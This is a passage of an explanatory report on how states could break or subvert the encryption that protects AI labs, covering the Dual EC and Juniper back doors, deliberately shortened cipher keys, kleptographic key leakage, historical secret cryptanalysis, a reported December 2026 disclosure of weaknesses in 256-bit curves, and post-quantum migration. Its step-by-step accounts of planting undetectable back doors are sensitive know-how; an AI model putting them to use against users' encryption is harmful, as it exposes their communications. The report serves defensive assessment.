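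Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive branch, gave an innocent explanation in 2014. He said the agency wanted the generator for its own devices, expected nobody else to use anything so ugly and slow, and was happy for others to choose different points. His account is hard to reconcile with the certification rule or the reported payment. But nobody has published d, so the case against the NSA rests on its documents and conduct.

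### From a predicted number to a decrypted connection

Real connections reveal less of a generator's output than the basic attack needs. In *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014) tested how much this matters by replacing P and Q in four libraries with points whose d they knew. They then attacked TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, using a small cluster with 16 processors.

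| Library | Circumstances | Longest attack time |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | Dual EC is the default | 2.4 seconds |
| BSAFE for Java | Dual EC is the default | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel | Attacker sees several connections in a row | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel | Attacker sees one connection | 183 minutes |
| OpenSSL, repaired | Attacker knows all the extra input | 1.2 seconds |
| OpenSSL, repaired | Attacker must guess the clock's microseconds | 83 minutes |

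Small engineering choices account for the differences. The C version of BSAFE sends enough consecutive random bytes to leave an attacker only 16 bits to guess, whereas the Java version leaves 32. OpenSSL mixes the time, a counter and a process number into the state, and each bit of these that the attacker doesn't know doubles the work. The researchers had to repair OpenSSL before they could attack it, because its certified version failed whenever Dual EC was on.

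In 2008 an NSA employee co-wrote a proposal called Extended Random, under which both sides of a TLS connection would exchange longer random values. The stated reason was "cryptographic parity", a phrase that Bernstein and colleagues found neither defined nor common. The extension could make the attack on Dual_EC_DRBG up to about 65,000 times faster. It never became a standard, but BSAFE for Java included it, though it was switched off.

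All these attacks also work on recorded traffic. If the devices that encrypt traffic on an AI lab's fibre links used such a generator and exposed enough of its output, an agency that knew d could record the traffic and decrypt it later without waiting for a mathematical breakthrough.

### How an intruder took over Juniper's back door

Juniper's NetScreen devices encrypted traffic between offices. In October 2008, the company released a version of their operating system, ScreenOS, that added Dual EC with Juniper's own Q. Juniper later said this was safe because Dual EC only supplied starting values for a second, trusted generator. But Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues reverse-engineered the software and found that the second generator never ran in the default configuration (*A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, 2016).

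The loop that should have called the second generator runs only while a counter is below 32. Another routine, which runs just before the loop, uses the same counter and sets it to 32, so the loop never runs. That routine also leaves raw Dual EC output where the rest of the program reads finished random numbers. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a shorter version of the paper, recounts that several experienced people overlooked the bug even though they knew the function probably contained one.

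The same release lengthened the random value that each device sends unencrypted from 20 bytes to 32, and an attacker needs at least about 26. Devices also began preparing these values in advance, so they usually generated the public value before the secret one, and an attacker could decrypt a connection using only its packets. The researchers confirmed this by buying a device, installing a Q whose d they knew and decrypting three connections of different types. They couldn't tell from the software whether anybody had planned the combination.

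In 2012 an intruder altered Juniper's source code, replacing the generator's Q with another point and updating the expected answer in the built-in self-test so that the test would still pass. Anyone who knew the d for Juniper's original Q lost access, and whoever made the new point presumably gained it. Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had discovered the change. Its first repair restored the old Q, and it committed to removing Dual EC only after press coverage of the researchers' results.

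Buchanan suspected the NSA of altering the software in 2008, but as far as the researchers could tell, Juniper's engineers made the changes themselves. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) offers a reason. According to a former intelligence official and three Juniper employees, the Defense Department required Dual EC for some future contracts, and Juniper agreed even though its engineers knew of the suspected back door. According to two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document, APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, made the 2012 change. China's foreign ministry objected to attributing attacks without conclusive evidence.

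If Bloomberg's account is right, pressure from one government created a weakness in the product, and another government's hackers exploited it against customers, who included the Defense Department and nine of the ten largest telecommunications companies. The second government needed only access to a supplier's source code, not influence over standards. Juniper warned customers that they could not tell whether anyone had intercepted and decrypted their traffic.

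### Keys that are shorter than they look

Dual EC's designers could hope that nobody else would find d. Other standards have had a cruder weakness: the cipher accepts a long key but uses only a small part of its strength. Each bit lost halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, and the attacker needs no secret beyond knowing that the bits are missing.

| Cipher | Where it is found | Nominal key | Effective key |
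|---|---|---|---|
| GEA-1 | Data on second-generation mobile phones | 64 bits | 40 bits |
| TEA1 | TETRA radios for industry and export | 80 bits | 32 bits |
| A TETRA end-to-end cipher | An extra layer for sensitive radio users | 128 bits | 56 bits |

The European standards institute ETSI issued the GEA-1 cipher for mobile data in 1998. The cipher fills three registers from its key and combines their contents to encrypt traffic. In 2021 Christof Beierle and colleagues showed that two of the registers can together start in only 2⁴⁰ of their 2⁶⁴ possible states. An attacker can search those and look up the third register in a table. To test whether the weakness might be an accident, the researchers generated a million random designs of the same kind, and none came close to being as weak. ETSI acknowledged that export rules had limited the cipher's strength. It had told manufacturers to drop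 GEA-1 by 2013, but the researchers still found it in several later smartphones.

TETRA is a radio standard, also from ETSI, for police forces, armies, railways and power companies. Its ciphers were secret until the Dutch security company Midnight Blue extracted them from a radio and announced its findings in 2023. One of them, TEA1, compresses its 80-bit key to 32 bits before encrypting. That leaves about 4.3 billion keys, which an ordinary graphics card can search in about a minute. ETSI denied that this was a back door and again cited export rules. At least some governments knew that the encryption was weaker than 80 bits. In a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2006, a supplier that wanted to sell TETRA equipment to Iran gave assurances that its encryption used fewer than 40 bits.

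After the 2023 findings, users with sensitive communications could protect themselves with end-to-end encryption on top of the radio standard. Midnight Blue reverse-engineered one such product and reported in August 2025 that a version of it used AES with a 128-bit key but first reduced the key to 56 bits. In 1998 a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, so any state could easily find one now. An attacker could also inject false voice traffic or replay old messages. An industry association, not ETSI, had designed the scheme, which came in several strengths for different markets. It isn't publicly known which police forces and armies bought the weakened version, or whether they knew it was weakened.

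Guards at an AI lab's data centres may carry TETRA handsets, although the lab won't send model weights over police radio. A more general problem is that a product's data sheet may accurately list "AES-128" without showing how many of the key's 128 bits contribute to security.

The CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, in 1970 for about $5.75 million. According to a 2020 investigation by the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF, which had obtained an internal CIA history, the company sold to more than 120 countries and rigged the machines for many of them. The NSA helped design algorithms that American and German codebreakers could solve, so the company didn't have to shorten the keys. Germany left the partnership in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

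Most of Crypto AG's staff didn't know who owned it, so they could build a product that was more secure than the owners wanted. In the late 1970s a newly hired engineer, Mengia Caflisch, helped design an algorithm that was too strong for the NSA. The factory had put it into 50 machines before managers intervened, and they sold those machines to banks to keep them away from foreign governments. A customer who interviewed the staff would have found them honest and competent, but would not have learned that other machines were weakened.

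### The seeds of the NIST curves

After 2013, other constants that the NSA had supplied looked suspicious too. The most important were the seeds for the elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000, because the NSA had never explained how it chose them. Much of the internet uses one of these curves, P-256, for signatures and key exchange. To define a curve, the designer puts a seed through a hash function, which scrambles it irreversibly, and derives part of the curve's equation from the result. This prevents the designer from choosing the equation directly, but a designer who knew of a rare class of weak curves could try different seeds until one produced a weak curve.

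Cryptographers have suspected the NSA wrongly or for commercial reasons before. Koblitz and Menezes write in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* that supporters of RSA encryption made similar claims in the early 1990s about a rival signature standard from the agency. The best account of where the curve seeds came from was that the NSA's Jerry Solinas had hashed a joke about deserving a raise and then forgotten the wording, which people spent years trying to guess.

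Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), published on 16 October, traced the seeds to an ordinary Unix random number generator started from the computer's clock, not to a sentence. According to Owen's summary, *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (2026), the company's AI model detected that in some of the seeds every group of 32 bits began with a zero, which is typical of that generator. It then ran the generator backwards from the seeds and found that the starting values were times between May 1997 and April 1998.

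Valsorda (2026) confirmed the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* by rewriting the procedure and regenerating the seeds. The program tried successive 20-byte blocks from the generator as seeds until one gave a usable curve. The P-256 seed was the 1,842nd in a run that started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

This leaves little room for a hidden choice. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. Even if the NSA could have picked any of those seconds and any of the first 16 usable curves in each run, it would have had about a billion options, or 2³⁰. Bernstein and Lange had described a technique for planting a weakness, but it needed about 2⁷⁰ options, a trillion times as many.

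No one has yet explained why the program skipped about half of the usable seeds, including one that came before the published seed in the P-256 run. With a billion options, the NSA could still have found a curve with a weakness that affects one in a billion. But Koblitz and Menezes had already argued that public researchers were unlikely to have missed such a weakness for so long. Valsorda now recommends the NIST curves over their best-known rival, which Bernstein designed.

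The finding doesn't make Dual EC more trustworthy, even though Dual EC usually ran on P-256. Its back door depends on the relation between the points P and Q, so it works even on a sound curve, and the origin of the NSA's Q remains secret. Before October, an assessor who judged constants only by whether their designer had explained them would have treated P-256 and Dual EC alike.

### Why testing doesn't reveal the flaw

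Certification laboratories give a generator a known starting state and compare its outputs with the standard's examples. A faithful copy of Dual EC passes because the back door is in the standard. Statistical tests could detect Dual EC's slight bias, but not whether anybody knows d. In the Juniper case, no test of the outputs could have shown that the intruder had changed the point Q. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS also failed to notice that the second generator never ran, a flaw that a careful reader of the code could have found.

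Adam Young and Moti Yung had worked out the theory in the 1990s under the name kleptography. They proposed hiding an attacker's public key inside a cryptographic program. For example, a program might perform two Diffie-Hellman exchanges with the base g. In the first, it picks a random secret number a and sends gᵃ. The attacker has a private key v, and the program contains the matching public key Y = gᵛ. For the second exchange, the program calculates Yᵃ and uses its hash as the secret instead of picking a new random number. The attacker, who has recorded gᵃ, raises it to the power v to get the same value, since (gᵃ)ᵛ = Yᵃ, and hashes it to get the second secret.

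The second number looks random to everyone else. An engineer who takes the program apart can find Y and prove that somebody tampered with the program, but still can't read the traffic without v. If the program runs inside a sealed chip, the engineer has to open the chip to find Y.

Mihir Bellare, Kenneth Paterson and Phillip Rogaway extended the argument to ordinary symmetric encryption in *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (2014). Many encryption schemes add a fresh random value to each message, so that the same text encrypts differently every time. A subverted program can use this freedom to leak the user's key one bit at a time. It encrypts the message, then runs a secret test that gives 0 or 1 for each encrypted result. If the answer doesn't match the next bit of the key, the program encrypts the message again with a new random value until it does, which takes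 two tries on average. It then sends the matching result. An eavesdropper who knows the secret test can recover a 128-bit key from 128 messages.

A subverted encryption program can produce messages that all decrypt correctly. Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway proved that a tester can't feasibly distinguish such a program from an unsubverted one by its outputs, even if the tester knows the user's key. Their remedy is a scheme that uses a counter instead of a random value and allows only one valid ciphertext for each key, message and counter value. A program that always produces decryptable messages can then output only that ciphertext, so a lab can check it by running a trusted program on the same inputs and comparing every byte.

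That proof assumes the subverted program never produces an invalid message. Jean Paul Degabriele, Pooya Farshim and Bertram Poettering objected in 2015 that a real attacker might accept a rare failure. A program could behave perfectly until it encrypts a specific secret phrase, then output the key, and a tester would practically never guess the phrase. Comparing every message in live use would catch this, but only when it happened. Key exchange is a bigger problem because it needs unpredictable secret numbers and so can't be fully deterministic.

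Some engineering practices make subversion harder. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* suggests using separate generators for public and secret values, and hashing a generator's output before sending any of it unencrypted. Hashing would have defeated the attack on Juniper. A reviewer can trace each random number through the source code back to an approved function and ask how the designer chose each constant.

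A tester can also copy the researchers' method of installing points with a known d. This test shows whether someone who holds the real d could exploit the product, but not whether anyone holds it. Running the test takes an afternoon, though preparing the modified software may take weeks.

### The dispute over post-quantum standards

The same distrust now affects post-quantum cryptography, the encryption meant to resist quantum computers. In August 2024 NIST published ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on keys, after an open competition that began in 2016. Daniel Bernstein, one of the most persistent critics of Dual EC, accuses NIST of concealing how much the NSA influenced the process, and sued for its records in 2022. In 2023 he argued that NIST had overestimated the security of the smallest version of Kyber, the design behind ML-KEM, by multiplying two figures that it should have added. NIST's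 Dustin Moody rejected the analysis and said that intelligent people could disagree on the question. Bernstein has helped design competing systems, so he has both expertise and a stake in the outcome.

A related argument concerns hybrids, which combine ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve exchange so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA has said it trusts ML-KEM and won't require hybrids in national security systems. In 2025 a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains TLS, took up a proposal to let connections use ML-KEM alone. Bernstein objected that this removes a safeguard that adds little overhead, to suit the NSA, and that an agency with a secret attack on ML-KEM would want this change. German and French security authorities also recommend hybrids.

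Supporters of the proposal reply that a single method needs less code and leaves fewer places for mistakes, that government suppliers need the option, and that everyone else can keep using hybrids. They can also point out that an international team of researchers, not the NSA, designed ML-KEM, and that cryptographers around the world have spent years attacking it in public. Rob Joyce, then the NSA's cybersecurity director, said in 2022 that the new standards would contain no back doors. The agency also plans to protect American secrets with ML-KEM, so a weakness that others might find would be dangerous for it. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an agency that believes in NOBUS expects others not to find the weakness.

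The mathematics gives better grounds for trusting ML-KEM. Dual EC had a fixed Q that somebody had to choose. ML-KEM's public key includes a large table of numbers, but the program generates a new table from a fresh random seed for each key pair. A designer therefore has no fixed value in which to plant a Dual EC-style backdoor. An unpublished attack on the underlying mathematics remains possible, but it would be a feat of codebreaking and could threaten even an honestly designed standard.

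A lab can't settle that question, but it can choose hybrids with little overhead. In the most common one, the elliptic-curve part adds 32 bytes in each direction to the more than 1,000 bytes that ML-KEM already sends each way.

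## Secret codebreaking

A government can also break encryption that nobody has tampered with, if its mathematicians discover an attack and keep it secret. The lab's code, settings and logs would look normal, and a hired tester can't try an attack they don't know about. How much a lab should worry depends on how far intelligence agencies are ahead of public research. A few old secrets have come out, and they give some idea of the size of that lead.

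### Differential cryptanalysis and DES

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the early 1970s with advice from the NSA, and the US government adopted it for unclassified data in 1977. DES uses eight lookup tables that replace groups of bits with other bits. Neither IBM nor the NSA would fully explain how the designers had chosen the tables, so critics suspected a back door.

In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new way to attack such ciphers, called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in chosen bits. DES mixes in its key with an operation called XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Mixing the same key into both messages leaves their difference unchanged, so the attacker can follow the difference without knowing the key. For example, 0110 and 0011 differ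 by 0101, and combining each with the key 1010 gives 1100 and 1001, which still differ by 0101. The lookup tables change the difference, but some changes are more likely than others. The attacker predicts the most likely difference just before the last round of encryption, then tries guesses for part of that round's key. The right guess produces the predicted difference more often than the wrong ones.

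DES resisted differential cryptanalysis surprisingly well. Biham and Shamir needed 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, about 140 trillion, and found that most changes to its substitution tables made the cipher much weaker. Don Coppersmith, one of its designers at IBM, explained in 1994 that his team had known the technique by 1974 and had chosen the tables to withstand it. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept quiet, because publishing the design criteria would have revealed the technique and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. Designers elsewhere didn't know to defend against it, and Biham and Shamir broke one version of FEAL, a Japanese cipher from the late 1980s, with about 2,000 chosen messages.

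The lead did not extend to every method of attack. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, a different method that broke DES with fewer messages. The tables offered no special resistance to it, so the designers had probably not known about it.

### How long other secrets lasted

GCHQ invented public-key encryption before the academics who became famous for it. James Ellis showed in 1970 that it was possible, Clifford Cocks found the method now called RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found the Diffie-Hellman key exchange in 1974. GCHQ revealed this only in December 1997. As far as the public record shows, it had made little use of the idea.

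The NSA also designed SHA, a hash function for computing short fingerprints of files, which NIST published in 1993. Two years later the agency added one small step to the design to correct a flaw that it didn't describe. In 1998 the French cryptographers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack that worked on the original but not on the corrected version.

| Discovery | Known in secret by | Found publicly | Gap |
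|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years |
| Possibility of public-key encryption | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
| RSA | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Diffie-Hellman exchange | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years |
| Flaw in the first SHA | 1995 | 1998 | 3 years |

The table can include only secrets that outsiders rediscovered or that an agency released. It would omit an attack that nobody else has found, so the agencies may now lead by more than two or three years. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the last American codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War, and that Snowden's documents revealed very little about codebreaking. But many more cryptographers work in public now than in 1974, which should make a 16-year lead harder to keep.

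### The collision attack in Flame

Flame, the espionage malware that posed as a Windows update, contained direct evidence of unpublished codebreaking. A signer normally computes the fingerprint of a file or certificate with a hash function, then signs the fingerprint. If an attacker can make two certificates with the same fingerprint, known as a collision, a signature on one is also valid for the other.

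Flame's makers used a Microsoft service that issued licensing certificates to companies and still relied on MD5, an old hash function. They prepared a harmless certificate and a forged one that could sign Windows software, adding calculated filler so that both had the same MD5 hash. They then had the service sign the harmless certificate and copied the signature to the forgery. Part of each certificate depended on the time of issue and a running count, so they had to predict both before sending the request, and probably failed many times.

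In 2012, the Dutch cryptographer Marc Stevens analysed the forged certificate used by the Flame malware and found traces of a collision method that differed from all published ones. The attackers had obtained the certificate by early 2010. The Washington Post reported that the United States and Israel had developed Flame together, but neither government confirmed this.

Flame shows that a state employed first-rate cryptanalysts, but not that it was far ahead of public research. In December 2008, Stevens and other researchers had publicly forged a certificate authority's certificate with an MD5 collision, using about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles. Microsoft could have stopped Flame's forgery by removing MD5 from one neglected service. Anyone with a complete list of the algorithms Microsoft used could have recommended that without knowing Flame's secret method.

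### Logjam and the price of a shared prime

Some secret attacks use publicly known methods, but nobody outside an intelligence agency has paid to carry them out. In 1977, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a DES key in about a day. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015), known as the Logjam paper, describes a similar opportunity to attack the Diffie-Hellman key exchange.

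The attack works because an eavesdropper can do most of the computation before seeing any traffic. In the example from the first section, the prime was 29, the base was 2, and one machine sent 7. The eavesdropper needs to find which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 29. In advance, they make a table for a few small primes: 2¹ leaves 2, 2⁵ leaves 3 and 2²² leaves 5. They then multiply 7 by powers of 2 until the remainder breaks down into primes from the table. 7 × 2³ is 56, which leaves 27, or 3³. Since 2⁵ leaves 3, 2¹⁵ leaves 27. Dividing by 2³ gives 2¹², so the secret number is 12.

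If another user of the same prime sends 11, the eavesdropper can reuse the same table. Dividing 11 × 2² by the prime leaves a remainder of 15, which is 3 × 5 and so matches 2²⁷. The secret number is therefore 27 − 2 = 25.

Making the table for a full-size prime takes a huge amount of computation, but key-exchange software often uses one of a few standard primes. Adrian and colleagues made the table for a 512-bit prime, a size that web servers still supported because of American export rules from the 1990s. This took a week on a few thousand processor cores, after which they could break a connection in about 70 seconds. An attacker on the network path could also trick many modern browsers and servers into using the old 512-bit option, and the table for this one prime left 7% of the million most popular websites vulnerable.

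"Imperfect Forward Secrecy" estimates that the preparation for a 1024-bit prime would take 45 million core-years on ordinary processors. Breaking each connection would then take about 30 core-days, or an hour on 720 cores. A machine built with special chips for the preparation would cost several hundred million dollars, the figure Buchanan quoted. The NSA's budget was about $10 billion a year.

Breaking one 1024-bit prime would have let an eavesdropper decrypt connections to 18% of the million most popular websites. Breaking a different one would have exposed 66% of the servers that ran a common type of VPN and 26% of servers using SSH, the usual tool for remote administration. Documents that Der Spiegel published in 2014 show that the NSA collected VPN key exchanges, sent them to high-performance computers and got back decrypted traffic. That fits an attack on a shared prime, but stolen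 passwords or tampered equipment could also explain it. Paul Wouters, who helped maintain a widely used VPN program, objected to the 66% figure because a server that accepts a weak prime in a scan may use a stronger one with real users.

The web's exposure has since mostly disappeared. The main browsers dropped this kind of Diffie-Hellman, and the current version of TLS doesn't allow primes shorter than 2048 bits. OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, turned off the weak 1024-bit prime by default. Old VPN boxes and industrial equipment may still use that prime, and attacking it has become cheaper. Most connections moved to elliptic curves, and nobody has published a comparable shortcut against those. As a result, much of the internet now relies on just two curves, P-256 and Curve25519, which both use numbers about 256 bits long.

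### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the NSA told the operators of America's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency explained that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use (Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

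Anthropic and OpenAI said on 5 December that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have always existed. The two companies did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They will move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and their critical systems sooner.

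Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. He saw no immediate threat and expected that only states, not criminals, could exploit it.

Many readers confused this with four papers on lattice cryptography that Anthropic had published on 30 November. Lattices are the mathematics behind ML-KEM and the matching signature standard, ML-DSA. One paper describes a quantum attack whose required computation would grow more slowly than expected as those systems got larger. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, concludes that at the systems' actual size the attack takes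 far more computation than known methods, which are already impractical. The panel recommends continuing the move to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI say the withheld weaknesses are unrelated to the papers and don't affect those standards. NIST (2026) also remains confident in the standards.

Outsiders can still only infer which algorithms the withheld findings affect. In its advisory, the NSA told operators to look for several algorithms, including every elliptic curve except two large ones, but allowed RSA with 3,072-bit keys and the larger curve P-384 as stopgaps. Valsorda (2026) concludes from this in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. He also argues that the attack must run on ordinary computers, since the NSA mentioned no breakthrough in building quantum ones. Both P-256 and Curve25519 are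 under suspicion, and the innocent origin of P-256's seed would not protect it against a general advance in mathematics.

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA. The list might therefore look the same without a new attack on the smaller curves, which is a good reason not to read so much into it. Soghoian notes that Bruce Schneier later added to his own post that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, though cryptographers use "broken" for any attack that takes less computation than expected, including impractical ones. The public evidence points to a weakness in 256-bit curves but does not establish how serious it is. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, whose company the government briefed, advised people to assume that RSA is affected too.

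Size could explain why P-384 is still on the NSA's list. The best published attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps against a 256-bit curve and 2¹⁹² against P-384. Suppose, as an illustration, that a new method cut both exponents by 40%. Breaking the 256-bit curve would then take about 2⁷⁷ steps, which a rich state could manage, while breaking P-384 would take about 2¹¹⁵, which nobody could.

Valsorda suggests that officials may mean the attack works but costs too much for most organisations. A high cost would protect a personal bank account better than an AI lab, because a single key exchange may protect the transfer of an entire model. An attack that costs $10 million per key could still be much cheaper than training that model. Breaking a key that signs the lab's software could also be worth the price, because the attacker would have to do it only once.

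### Private labs with an agency's secrets

Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses and kept them for its own use. If so, it let the rest of the world plan a slow migration on false assumptions. Whitehouse's statement that the discovery is new is weak evidence against this, since an agency that had been using the attack would be unlikely to admit it. In 2015 the NSA removed P-256 from its list of approved algorithms, which puzzled Koblitz and Menezes in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*. Either secret knowledge of the weaknesses or ordinary caution could explain the removal.

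Whatever the NSA knew, two private companies now have the kind of knowledge people used to associate only with signals agencies, and they acquired it within months while testing general-purpose models. Other companies with strong models may well repeat the discovery, and Anthropic and OpenAI warn that "American labs are not the only research labs". The announcement makes this easier because rivals now know there is something to find and can guess from the NSA's list where to look.

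This gives foreign intelligence services another reason to attack the labs. A description of the method might fit in a short document. The weights of the unreleased models would be even more valuable, since a thief could use them to look for further attacks. The labs have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, but they rent computers from outside companies and their staff don't hold security clearances by default. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi (2026) recalls that rumours about such discoveries circulated before the official warnings, although some came from a misread blog post.

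The discovery also makes the client better able than the tester to try the attack, which is the reverse of the usual situation. Anthropic or OpenAI could test its method on its own encrypted traffic, but a red team it hired would not know which algorithm to attack.

### Harvest now, decrypt later

A new attack also works on old traffic if somebody recorded it. In the Venona project, American codebreakers began working in 1943 on stored Soviet telegrams, which were readable only because the Soviets had reused some of their encryption keys. They identified the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs in 1949 from messages several years old, and continued to work on the wartime traffic until 1980.

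The NSA now says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. In June 2026 the White House had said only that they might be, according to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). Neither gave examples, and a state would have no reason to reveal its archive. The NSA's rules, which Snowden leaked in 2013, allowed it to keep encrypted communications for as long as they were useful for codebreaking. Since bulk interception systems can already copy the traffic, a lab should assume that somebody is storing at least its most interesting connections.

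Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a simple test of whether to worry. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years needed to move to new encryption, and z the years until an attacker can break the old encryption. There is a problem if

x + y > z

because the last message under the old encryption goes out in year y and must stay secret until year x + y. More exactly, an attacker who records everything can read a message in time to benefit if the sender sent it after year z − x. When z − x is negative, the exposed messages include some that the lab has already sent.

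Suppose model weights stay valuable for two years and research ideas for six. A lab on a slow schedule takes three years to migrate, while one on Anthropic and OpenAI's new schedule takes about half a year. The last column assumes the break comes in four years.

| Secret | x | y | x + y | Recorded traffic at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, slow migration | 2 | 3 | 5 | One year: the last year of the migration |
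| Weights, fast migration | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | None |
| Ideas, slow migration | 6 | 3 | 9 | Five years, starting two years ago |
| Ideas, fast migration | 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 | Two and a half years, starting two years ago |

In this example, moving quickly fully protects the weights and halves the exposure of research ideas, but it can't protect calls and messages that an attacker has already recorded. Users' conversations about their health may need to stay private for the rest of their lives, so they fail the test under almost any assumption. Steven Bellovin, a retired Columbia University computer scientist, is less worried about ordinary data. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), he contrasts secrets the government needs to keep for 75 years with his Amazon purchases, which he doesn't mind somebody reading about in 75 years.

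The value of z is hard to estimate because it depends on when the attacker can break the encryption, which may be before the public learns of it. If public researchers expect a break in four years but an agency is two years ahead of them, z is 2. Weights sent at any time during the migration, even the fast one, would then be at risk. For an attacker who already has a practical version of the December attack, z is zero for any encryption it breaks.

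Official deadlines look slow compared with these numbers. An executive order of June 2026 requires important federal systems to adopt post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures a year later, according to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026). Britain has also kept 2030 as the deadline for its highest-priority systems.

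Signatures need a different calculation. Forging one next year doesn't let an attacker impersonate a server today, so recording old signatures achieves nothing, and the lab only has to replace its signing keys before the break (y must be less than z). But replacing them takes longer, because every machine that still accepts the old key remains open to forgeries, and some machines have such keys built into their hardware.

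### Hybrid key exchange

The quickest protection against future decryption is a hybrid key exchange. The most widely available version, X25519MLKEM768, combines Curve25519 with ML-KEM in four steps:

1. The user's machine sends two fresh public keys, one for Curve25519 and one for ML-KEM.
2. The server answers with its own Curve25519 public key. It also creates a random secret, locks it with the user's ML-KEM key and sends the result.
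3. Both machines calculate the elliptic-curve secret, and the user's machine unlocks the ML-KEM secret.
4. Each machine joins the two secrets and hashes them, together with a record of the exchange, to produce the symmetric keys for the connection.

An attacker who discovers one secret still can't calculate the final keys, because the hash scrambles it together with the one they don't know.

Hybrids keep the older method because ML-KEM has had less time to survive attacks. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) is surprised by the NSA's sudden urgency because post-quantum algorithms are new. The cryptographers on CIRG's panel also encourage hybrids. The NSA, which had long preferred ML-KEM alone, now explicitly accepts them. Valsorda counts this in the NSA's favour, as a sign that its earlier objections really were about simplicity.

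If 256-bit curves have been broken, though, the usual hybrid's security depends entirely on ML-KEM. To keep two working layers, a lab could use the standard combination of ML-KEM with P-384, at least for links that carry model weights. It should also refuse connections that offer only the old key exchange, since an attacker will record whichever connections are weakest. Whitehouse estimates that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of Britain's internet traffic, so users' browsers may be better protected than a lab's internal tools and VPN appliances.

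### What symmetric encryption still protects

None of the discoveries disclosed so far affects AES. The best known quantum attack on a symmetric cipher, Grover's algorithm, at most halves the effective length of the key. A 256-bit key would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps to find, far beyond any foreseeable machine. The NSA's list of quantum-resistant algorithms therefore keeps AES with 256-bit keys (Stern, 2026).

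AES protects data only if no attacker can get its key by breaking something else. The table shows what would happen to different parts of a lab if an attacker could break 256-bit elliptic curves.

| Part of the system | How it gets or uses its keys | Result of the break |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | AES key that never leaves a protected device | Still secret |
| Backup of the weights | AES key encrypted with an elliptic-curve key and stored beside the file | Readable by anyone who copies both |
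| Fibre link between sites | AES keys that staff carry to both ends | Still secret |
| Fibre link between sites | Elliptic-curve exchange alone | Recorded transfers become readable |
| Staff and customer connections | Hybrid exchange | Secret while ML-KEM holds |
| Software updates | Elliptic-curve signature | Attacker can sign false updates |

A lab that reports "AES-256 everywhere" could match any combination of these rows. To find out which ones apply, someone has to trace each AES key to its source and list every public-key method used along the way. The NSA has told operators of national security systems to begin with a similar inventory. This work requires access to designs and settings but no secret mathematics, so a private assessor can do it without knowing which algorithm the two labs' models have weakened.

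## How AI security frameworks count these avenues

Labs seldom tell outsiders how their links are encrypted or which governments could give orders to their suppliers. They are more likely to cite a security level, often one of RAND's five. Whether that level covers a state-only avenue depends on which attacks its designers considered and which attackers they thought could carry them out.

### RAND's list of attacks

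For its 2024 report, RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights and interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and six government national security staff. An attack qualified for the list if there was evidence that somebody had done it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that had no public evidence. A few methods known mainly to intelligence agencies qualified under the last rule.

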